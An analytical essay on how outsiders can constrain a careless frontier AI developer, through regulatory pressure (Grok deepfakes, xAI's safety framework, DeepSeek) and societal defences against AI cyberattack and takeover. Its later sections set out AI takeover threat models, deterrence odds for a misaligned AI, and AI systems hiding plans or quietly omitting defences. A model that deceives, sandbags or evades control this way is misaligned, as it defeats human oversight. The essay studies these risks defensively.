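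xAI's record gives some support to the doubt about competitors. The company was willing to import safety work and did so quickly, but it took the easy parts, altered some of them, and stopped reporting the most relevant one. A handoff would demand far more, including a judgement about whether an AI system deserves trust, and a company without serious safety staff would have nobody qualified to make it. On the other hand, xAI had only published papers and code to work from. A company that had stopped competing could send its own engineers to help, if the new leader let them in.

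The roadmap predicts that competitors would use an alignment solution if it were cheap enough, but that companies racing hard would reject an expensive one. A leader that stopped before its researchers had made the solution cheap would be taking a large risk. If a careless company then overtook it, stopping would have created the bottom tier and turned some of the world's most experienced safety researchers into outsiders.

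The leader could improve its chances by bargaining first. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* suggested that companies find ways to prove how far ahead they are without revealing their methods, and combine this with enforceable promises to yield under agreed conditions. A leader could similarly offer to stop only if its rivals made a binding commitment to adopt its safety measures. It would have to get that commitment while still ahead, because once overtaken it would have little left to offer.

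## Public and legal pressure on a developer

A company that sees no gain in a safety measure may still adopt it if outsiders make refusing expensive. The invented company rejected a $5 million filter because it would save only $3 million. A one-in-ten chance of a $30 million fine for going without the filter would add an expected $3 million to the saving. The company would then gain by installing it, even though no researcher had made it cheaper. This pressure aims to change one company's conduct, unlike campaigns for a national or international slowdown in AI.

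Most channels of pressure depend on one another. Journalists and campaigners can find out what a company did and tell people who can punish it. Customers can switch to another company, and a government can forbid its staff to use a product. Courts can award damages to people who show that the company injured them. Regulators can demand documents, impose fines and sometimes have a feature switched off, if a law covers what the company did.

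Investors could refuse to fund a careless company, but they may well discourage caution instead. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's argument that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns.

### Grok's image editing

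In late December 2025, Musk's social network X began letting users edit posted images with Grok. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs. Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

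X first restricted the feature on 8 January, when it limited image generation to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office complained that this turned "the creation of unlawful images into a premium service", but added that it proved X could act quickly when it wanted to (The Week, *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation (Ofcom, 2026).

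Two days later X announced stricter limits, which *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) attributes to the global backlash. X said that users, including paying ones, could no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also stopped users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (statement quoted in Newswav's *Elon Musk's X restricts Grok photo editing*).

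The limits had gaps at first, and on the morning of 15 January people in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still use Grok to make images of real people in swimwear. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) explains that X had reportedly changed Grok's public account but not the Grok assistant built into the site. Ofcom welcomed the measures but kept its investigation open.

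Later that month the European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It wanted to find out whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's features and sent the Commission a report before launching them, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). A law professor told EUobserver (*Grok's illegal online content*) that if X broke the law, the Commission can order it to change or switch off the feature and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

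More than ten months later, the Commission had not announced a result. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

A developer has less reason to fear fines when its home government helps fight them, as the US government is trying to do for X. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches, including misleading verification badges. The Commission approved X's plan to comply in July 2026, but X was still asking a European court to annul the fine (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case, its second intervention for a Musk company in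 three months (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

X restricted a popular feature within about two weeks of the first complaints. The press, campaigners and several governments acted at the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most. The most durable result is probably an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, which took effect in December 2026 and also applies to other companies. There is much less evidence that X changed how it assesses risks before a launch, and those assessments would matter more with a dangerous model.

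### xAI's late safety framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including xAI, promised to publish policies for evaluating and limiting severe risks. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and twelve had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

xAI's first attempt was the draft of February 2025, with its missing limits. The company said it would publish an updated version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The finished framework appeared on 20 August, more than three months late and a month after the press criticism of Grok 4. Campaigners may have hastened it.

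A week after publishing its 50% limit on lying in the honesty test MASK, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied in 71.9% of cases. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because people would use the model for programming, not as a general assistant. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that the limit had no exception for programming models. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, in The Information, brought the story to a wider audience. According to Gallagher, the next model in the dispute, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

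Drew's article appeared as California's governor signed SB 53, a law requiring the largest developers to follow their own safety policies. xAI kept the 50% limit in its revision that December but removed it in the June 2026 revision, after about ten months. The June version follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Critics had complained that the 2025 framework did not mention models used only inside the company. The later version is better in this respect, since xAI promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI seems to have promised more because of the law, but it also made the promise harder to check. The Future of Life Institute saw a similar pattern at five developers. They published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but some of these lacked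 numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's R1 became popular worldwide in January 2025, and regulators quickly noticed that the company was storing users' data in China. Italy's data protection authority sent the company questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. But Italians could still use the website, so on 30 January the authority banned DeepSeek from processing their data.

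South Korea's regulator asked similar questions and got much further. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) describes the case, and the table draws on that paper.

| | Italy and the rest of the EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Denied that EU law applied | Admitted that it had overlooked Korean law |
| Local representative | Late May, after an order from Greece | Late February |
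| Way for users to keep their prompts out of AI training | None by January 2026 | 17 March |
| Outcome | Italian ban still in force a year later | App withdrawn on 15 February, back on 28 April |

DeepSeek also stopped sending new prompts from South Korean users to a company owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent. DeepSeek had not met every demand when its app returned. The regulator had told it to delete the prompts it had already sent, and an official said nobody had yet verified the deletion, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. But DeepSeek had accepted the regulator's recommendations, which gave them the same legal effect as an official order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

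Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons for the difference. The Korean regulator had a reputation for severe penalties and once ordered a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korean law made it easier to hold foreign companies responsible through their local offices. And DeepSeek may have wanted South Korean customers more than those of any single European country. They add that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees at the time and may simply have been overwhelmed.

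Other governments stopped their staff from using DeepSeek without making any demands of the company. Australia, Taiwan, Canada, Belgium and the Czech Republic were among those that barred it from official devices or systems, mostly over fears of spying. The company lost some customers but had nothing it could fix to win them back.

None of this stopped DeepSeek's growth. Its downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, and Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research that puts its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. They conclude that a company can become very large while treating Western markets as optional. The restrictions also didn't affect copies of R1 that people had already downloaded. They concerned personal data and national security, so DeepSeek could have met every Korean demand without checking whether its models had hidden aims.

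### Harms without victims

Grok's victims could see the pictures, show them to a reporter and point to laws against them. Regulators could establish much of their case against DeepSeek by reading its privacy policy. Outsiders had weaker grounds for pressure when xAI broke its 50% limit, because no one had been hurt and the company had broken only its own rule.

The risk of losing control of AI matters most here, but it is even harder to act on, and the threat of punishment works least well against it. Suppose a developer trains a model in a way that teaches it to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. Nobody is injured at the time, customers are happy because the model works well, and there is no plaintiff. If the model later causes a catastrophe, perhaps nobody will be left to collect a fine, and any fine would come too late to prevent the harm.

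Smaller incidents can give outsiders a way to put pressure on a developer. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, was logged in detail and was covered by laws against hacking, and it led OpenAI to let investigators in. But the warning signs at OpenAI in May and June involved no harm to anyone outside the company, so no outsider had a reason to complain about them.

Legislators have begun to pass the missing laws. California's law covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition, which xAI quotes in its framework, includes incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Because the law covers risks, a regulator can act before anyone is harmed, if it can find out what the company is doing.

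### Whether a regulated company is still in the bottom tier

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can restrict a model and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty under California's law as $1 million per violation.

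Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflict of interest, and the developer must publish a redacted version of their report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so campaigners can't sue under it.

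A company is in the bottom tier only if no government restrains it, so an effective law would move it out of that tier even if it hired no safety staff. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has a safety plan and follows it. But if the plan leaves every important decision to the judgement of managers who don't believe in the danger, the company can pass the audit, carry on as before and remain in the bottom tier.

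The Commission's power to restrict a model could make a real difference if used in time, but its record on Grok is not encouraging. In more than ten months it reached no decision about images that anyone could see, and a hidden aim in a model would be far harder to prove.

Regulation might also help by changing who works at the company. Illinois will require large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report problems, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries for the directors. The company will need people to run this system and answer the auditors' questions. These compliance staff may know little about misalignment and have no power to delay a launch, but a few might care about the problem, which would make the company more like the one with ten worried employees. Outside auditors who understood the subject would also visit each year.

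### Leaving the market or keeping the model inside

A developer might escape a law by leaving the place where it applies. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Italian stores within about a day of the first questions. The Illinois law covers developers whose models are accessible to users in the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A company might avoid it by blocking those users, much as X blocked certain images by location.

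Withdrawing from a market costs some companies more than others. An American developer that shut out California, New York and Illinois would lose a large part of its home market, while a Chinese one might lose little. Withdrawal also protects people from only some harms. DeepSeek stops collecting Italians' data when it stops serving them, but a developer that stops selling its model in Europe leaves Europeans in just as much danger from a system that escapes human control in Texas or Hangzhou.

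The developer's other way to avoid this pressure is to keep its strongest model for internal use. Illinois legislators partly anticipated this. Developers' plans must cover the risks of using models internally (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) and how developers protect the weights of unreleased models (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But a developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys that model, so outsiders might never learn that a stronger one existed unless an auditor or an employee told them.

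The audit requirement also applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An independent start-up with investor funding and no sales would fall below that threshold, however capable its AI. The law would therefore be weakest against a company that gave up selling products to focus on automating its own research, the first step in Kokotajlo's path to AI takeover.

The Illinois audits may not happen. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress passed such a law before 2028, a bottom-tier developer in the United States might face European rules and very little regulation at home.

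### Whether pressure backfires

Some people think that pressure makes a careless company more secretive. Critics can attack a bad test result more easily than a failure to publish one. In August 2025 xAI removed the name of the UK government's AI Security Institute from its account of outside tests of Grok 4, without announcing the change. Nobody outside the company knows why, but readers could no longer tell who had done the testing.

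Pressure can also distort what a company believes about its own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them would have required a costly slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. At a company with less careful staff, the same incentive could lead people to avoid tests that might produce unwelcome results.

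A developer can also comply with a safety law in name only. Gallagher describes how Anthropic, shortly before California's law took effect, published a separate and much thinner document to satisfy it. The document listed levels of risk but attached no binding measures to them, and Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in a voluntary policy that the law did not cover. Anthropic had supported the law and has more safety staff than most, so a bottom-tier company is unlikely to do better.

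Public pressure can't make a bottom-tier company much less open, because such a company already discloses little. xAI was silent about Grok 4 before the worst of the criticism. Even token compliance helped outsiders, who caught the 71.9% result by comparing two xAI documents, neither of which had existed a month earlier. California could now fine a company that broke its published policy in the same way.

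This reply is weaker now that companies have had time to adjust. Once a promise is legally binding, the easiest response is to promise less, and both Anthropic's thin document and xAI's missing limit are consistent with this. The argument for pressure therefore depends on someone other than the developer setting the minimum. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project and so has a stake in the question, compares AI with accounting, where an expert body writes the standards, a government agency oversees that body, and companies can't choose the rules their auditors apply. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that it is too early to write such standards into law, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what the standards should be. An expert body could revise its standards more quickly than a legislature, but it would need people who understood the leader's newest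 models, and a bottom-tier leader would not want to explain them.

The worry that pressure will make developers more secretive is stronger for those that already cooperate. OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' records after the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators admitted that fear of discouraging other companies had influenced some of what they wrote. Campaigners who punish a company for what it discloses voluntarily may get less from it next time. They risk much less with a company that discloses nothing. They can ask it for something specific, such as a numerical limit, a publication date or the name of the person who can stop a release, so that anyone can see whether the company has provided it.

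## The case for building defences in society

People outside AI companies can use societal defences to prevent, limit or repair harm from AI, whatever the developer does. A hospital, for example, can protect itself from hackers by repairing its software, keeping copies of patient records offline and buying a generator to keep patients alive if an attack cuts the power. Unlike safety techniques and public pressure, these defences don't aim to make the developer's AI less dangerous.

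*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI without trying to change which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. The paper compares it with climate policy, where countries can cut emissions or prepare for a hotter climate, and cites an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to preparation.

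### Three stages of an attack on a hospital

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. An example of such harm would be criminals using an AI model to write convincing emails to a hospital's staff, steal a password and shut down the hospital's computers for ransom.

Avoidance makes criminals less likely to try hacking a hospital. The hospital could stop publishing its staff's contact details, and governments could agree to prosecute hackers across borders. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The hospital could train staff to recognise fraudulent emails, let only a few people into its most sensitive systems, and use AI to find and fix weaknesses in its software. Remedies limit the damage if the criminals get in. Backup power and offline records would let doctors keep treating patients, and staff who had practised restoring the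 computers could do it faster.

An AI agent might attack the same hospital for its own purposes, such as taking over the computers. The threat of prison would not deter the agent, but most of the other measures would still help.

Writers on this subject often use the word resilience, which Bernardi and colleagues define as society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points out a tension between preserving a system and changing it. A hospital that restored the same vulnerable network after an attack would have recovered without becoming safer.

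### Defensive acceleration and money for resilience

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains the idea as building technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to central authorities. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration.

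Buterin thinks each part is necessary. If people spread technology widely without favouring defence, they risk catastrophe, or a permanent ruler who takes power by offering protection. If they build defences under central control, the central authority may itself be the danger. If they try to stop technological progress, whoever cheats will get ahead.

Buterin, the best-known advocate of building defences, would not rely on them alone if time were short. The objection he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who argued that superintelligence might be only six years away and that defences would take much longer. In response, he supported legal liability for harm from AI. If stronger measures proved necessary, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

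Resilience has since attracted official support and a lot of money. A paper from the think tank RAND (2026) recommends making it the central goal of AI policy. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 British grants of up to £200,000 each. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) promised $100 million over five years for work on emerging technologies, including the defence of hospitals and power grids. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit arm, was finalising more than $130 million in grants. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion in the years ahead on AI resilience and medical research combined. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

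### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on societal defences in the bottom tier has four premises:

1. The leading developer will not restrain itself.
2. Defenders can act without its consent.
3. Defenders get comparable tools before the harm becomes overwhelming.
4. The harm comes in forms that defenders can contain.

The developer's lack of restraint makes the defences necessary. The other three premises have to hold for the defences to be enough.

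### If the leader changes its mind

A reckless developer may become more careful. X restricted Grok's image editing within about two weeks, and a frightening accident could persuade a bottom-tier company to hire safety staff. Outsiders who expect such a change might prefer to focus on pressuring the company.

But reform at the leading company would protect the hospital only until other developers caught up. Bernardi and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some of these developers will release models without safeguards, so the hospital needs protection even if the leader reforms.

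### Acting without permission

The early internet shows how much defenders can do by themselves. Computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with better browsers, automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. Attackers could use the same free tools for finding flaws, but defenders had better access to their own systems.

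A hospital may not need the developer's consent to strengthen its defences, but it needs money, skilled staff and often government help. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that hospitals, schools and power grids are under-defended, and that the US government is bad at the coordinated work that resilience requires. In the forum discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that even after Covid, society had not stopped laboratories from making viruses more dangerous.

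The best answer to Yudkowsky's objection is that defenders don't all have to act together. One hospital's offline records protect its patients even if every other hospital does nothing. To motivate the rest, Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This might work on a cloud computing company, but a hospital that cannot afford security probably cannot afford damages either. Yudkowsky's objection is a better reason to expect defences to arrive late and unevenly than to think outsiders cannot build them.

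### The race between spread and preparation

Defenders have some time to prepare because a new capability usually starts out expensive and rare. AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before it spreads an "adaptation buffer", when people know what criminals will soon be able to do but criminals cannot do it yet.

In the invented timeline below, the leading company's newest model becomes able to break into a typical hospital's network in month 0. Criminals get a model that can do the same in month 9. Hospitals normally need eight months to prepare.

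| Situation | Hospitals start | Hospitals ready | Attacks possible from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals learn of the danger when the company releases its model | Month 4 | Month 12 | Month 9 | Exposed for 3 months |
| The same, but AI tools halve the preparation time | Month 4 | Month 8 | Month 9 | Ready 1 month early |
| Outsiders predict the danger three months ahead | Month −3 | Month 5 | Month 9 | Ready 4 months early |
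| The company's own model escapes and attacks at once | Month 0 | Month 8 | Month 0 | Exposed for 8 months |

Early warning helps as much as faster work. Toner praises AI companies for testing how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon, because such tests show what is coming. A bottom-tier company might not run them, and outsiders would then have to predict the risks from older or weaker models.

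The buffer protects the hospital from criminals because their AI lags behind the leader's. It doesn't protect against the leader's own AI, so even with three months' warning, the hospital would be exposed to that AI for five months. Toner says her argument is about misuse and that she is much less confident adaptation would help with AI takeover.

Society could also fail to use the buffer. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* includes a fictional scenario in which an open-weight model matches the leading system after four months. Hackers get hold of versions without safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms shops, delivery networks and local governments. The developer had urged everyone to improve their security, but few had listened.

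Even defenders who start on time may have worse tools than the attacker. More than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter in August 2026 asking leading developers to give defenders model access, money and practical help, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing, model access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. If a bottom-tier company took the lead and refused to take part, the lab would have to use the second-best models.

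Whether second-best AI is good enough depends on how far it trails the leader. Kokotajlo fears that well-aligned AI systems six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose to it. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the lead, but he expects making AI safe to set a careful company back by more than that. Tom Davidson replied that a takeover would take years, as would building physical defences, so a six-month lag seemed tolerable. They disagree mainly about how quickly an AI could turn intelligence into power over the physical world, which nobody has been able to test.

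### Harm that defenders can contain

Criminals who attack a hospital usually want money, so a hospital that recovers quickly has largely beaten them. An AI takeover is much harder to contain, but Buterin (2025) argues in *My response to AI 2027* that defences could still make a difference. He is responding to a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases and sends drones after the survivors.

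Buterin complains that the AI in this scenario gains enormous power while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though people cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories, the second-strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings. He thinks the AI would be far from certain to win through disease, hacking or mass persuasion.

His hopes depend on three conditions: the AI must not control all the local authorities that run physical security, it must not be able to disable every country's defences at once by hacking, and it must not control information so completely that people see no need to defend themselves. The first condition could fail without any attack, because companies and governments in Kokotajlo's default path willingly give AI systems more and more control.

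Defences can help even if they would probably not stop a determined attack. Buterin argues that an AI with a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure could deter it. The effect would depend on how capable the AI was. Suppose that a takeover has five independent steps and all of them must succeed. These figures are invented:

| Attacker | Chance of success at each step | Chance of takeover |
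|---|---|---|
| Somewhat stronger than the defenders, few defences | 80% | 33% |
| The same attacker, good defences | 60% | 8% |
| Far stronger than the defenders, few defences | 99% | 95% |
| The same attacker, good defences | 97% | 86% |

An AI that could get a fifth of what it wanted by cooperating might gamble on a 33% chance of getting everything, but not on an 8% chance. It would still take the gamble at 86%. The AI would also be harder to deter if it expected its developer to replace it soon, because it would lose its position even if it cooperated.

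The table applies only if the attacker uses a method the defenders have thought of. Abram Demski, another participant in the forum discussion, argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people could predict. Even if the hospital fixed all its own software, the AI might persuade the company that maintains its scanners to install a harmful update.

An attacker only somewhat more capable than the defenders has a harder time. It might set off an alarm while still copying files. If the hospital had divided its network into separate parts, the attacker might need days to get from one to the next, and staff could disconnect the remaining machines. Even if it locked every record, the hospital might have good backups. Each layer of defence gives people another chance to detect the attack, delay it or make it fail.

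Defenders could also depend on the AI they needed protection from. Demski pointed out that a group of misaligned AI systems could fail to invent the defences that threatened their plans, or make poor versions. Davidson suggested asking a developer's AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and comparing its list with one from human experts. An excellent idea missing from the AI's list would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted this would settle anything, because people would disagree about which omissions were suspicious. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to make the effort. A bottom-tier company has no staff responsible for such work, though outsiders could try a small-scale version on a released model.

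Bernardi and colleagues suggest guarding against a gradual loss of control by limiting automation where mistakes would be serious, requiring human approval for important decisions, and giving agencies the power to remove harmful AI systems from their roles, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. These measures work only if officials still want to use them and do not rely on the same AI systems for advice.

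Defences are most promising against criminals and the first misaligned systems, which may be dangerous without being far more capable than everyone else. They are unlikely to protect people from a superintelligence with no rival near its level. Buterin accepts that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead. Kokotajlo expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in his scenario, but still thinks people would probably lose once the company and the government trusted a deceptive superintelligence. For systems between these extremes, good defences could raise the capability an AI needs to take over, which would give outsiders longer to find and stop it.

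### An excuse for recklessness

A developer could use other people's defences to justify its own carelessness. Its managers might say that if hospitals can withstand AI attacks, there is less need to delay a model that makes such attacks easier. The developer might also look responsible by paying for some of the defences, without changing how it trains its models.

The worry that societal defences give developers an excuse to take risks applies less to a bottom-tier company, which was already taking them without an excuse. It matters more for governments and careful rivals, who might relax their own rules. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to work on AI itself, and the OpenAI Foundation includes the safety of AI models among its four resilience programmes, but neither approach prevents a developer from treating defences as a substitute.

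Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience has the advantage of imposing no costs on AI companies, but that leaves hospitals and taxpayers to bear the costs of a danger that developers helped create. In the Centre for Future Generations scenario, small businesses resent having to buy protection from the same industry that released the unsafe models. If a government were willing to make developers liable, some of the cost would move back to them.

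### Defences and surveillance

Some defences give dangerous powers to whoever runs them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that bombings after the invention of dynamite helped lead to wider FBI surveillance. Buterin discusses an extreme proposal for preventing technological disasters, in which everyone would wear a device that continuously uploaded video and sound for machines to inspect. A government could use such a system against its opponents. A misaligned AI that took control of it would know where everyone was and what they were planning.

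More modest schemes carry some of the same risk. Britain is putting £70 million into a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The centre could help hospitals that have no security experts. But if it kept a list of unfixed weaknesses, an attacker who stole the list would know where to attack.

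Buterin proposes to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where possible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could wear enough body armour to be safe. He would decide case by case. A hospital's generator and offline records give nobody power over anyone else, so outsiders can build such defences freely. A national system that reads every hospital's network traffic needs a much stronger justification, as well as limits on who can see the data and a way for hospitals to disconnect if someone takes over the system.

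## Defences in computing, biology and against unauthorised AI agents

A hospital can install updates that repair its software, but it usually depends on other people to write them. Much commercial software contains open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse and which small groups of volunteers often maintain. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving defenders AI models that find flaws in such code, hoping the flaws would be repaired before attackers had equally good models.

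### How quickly AI got better at attacking networks

AISI, the British institute that tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell by how much, because the two models solved nearly all of its longest tasks, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

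These tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. AISI therefore also tests models on simulated company networks, including one with the 32-step attack that V4 Pro did not complete. The table shows how often newer models completed every step.

| Model | 32-step network | Second, harder network | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 attempts | None | AISI |
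| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported | AISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | None reported | OpenAI |

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* is the source for the earlier version's result, and OpenAI is the source for GPT-5.6 Sol's. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.5 scored only 2 of 10. With ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6. But the later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the second network, and it did so without a new product launch.

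The simulated networks are small and have no defenders, and the attacker starts with access to them. The results therefore show how fast attackers' tools are improving, but not how often those tools would succeed against a well-run hospital. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

### From finding a flaw to repairing it

When a model reports a possible flaw, a specialist reproduces it to check that it is real and judge its severity. Someone then checks that no fix exists and sends a private report to the people who maintain the software. They write a repair, called a patch, and release it as an update, which every user then has to install. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

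AI has made the search for software flaws much faster. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview before the public could use it. Most of them found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic announced about 150 more members, including organisations in power, water and healthcare, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

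The members found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches for more than 135,000 flaws, including those Anthropic found itself. That is about seven patches per 100 flaws, though one patch may repair several flaws and only 33 organisations supplied figures.

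Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes a running count. The May figures below come from its first update and from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
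| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Maintainers fixed about 100 a month over this period, so at that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true number of unpatched flaws is probably lower, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and some of the reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check.

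Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, is more critical. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, and only 15 new ones since September. The ledger is probably incomplete. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) points out that Anthropic left it unchanged from May until about the start of September, and he has traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic. But even the higher count of 629 repairs is less than 2% of the possible flaws.

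The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had examined 34 of the 45 reports he received from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The two figures measure different things, because a reviewing firm can confirm a real bug that the maintainer already knows about or sees no reason to fix, and Anthropic counts these among its successes.

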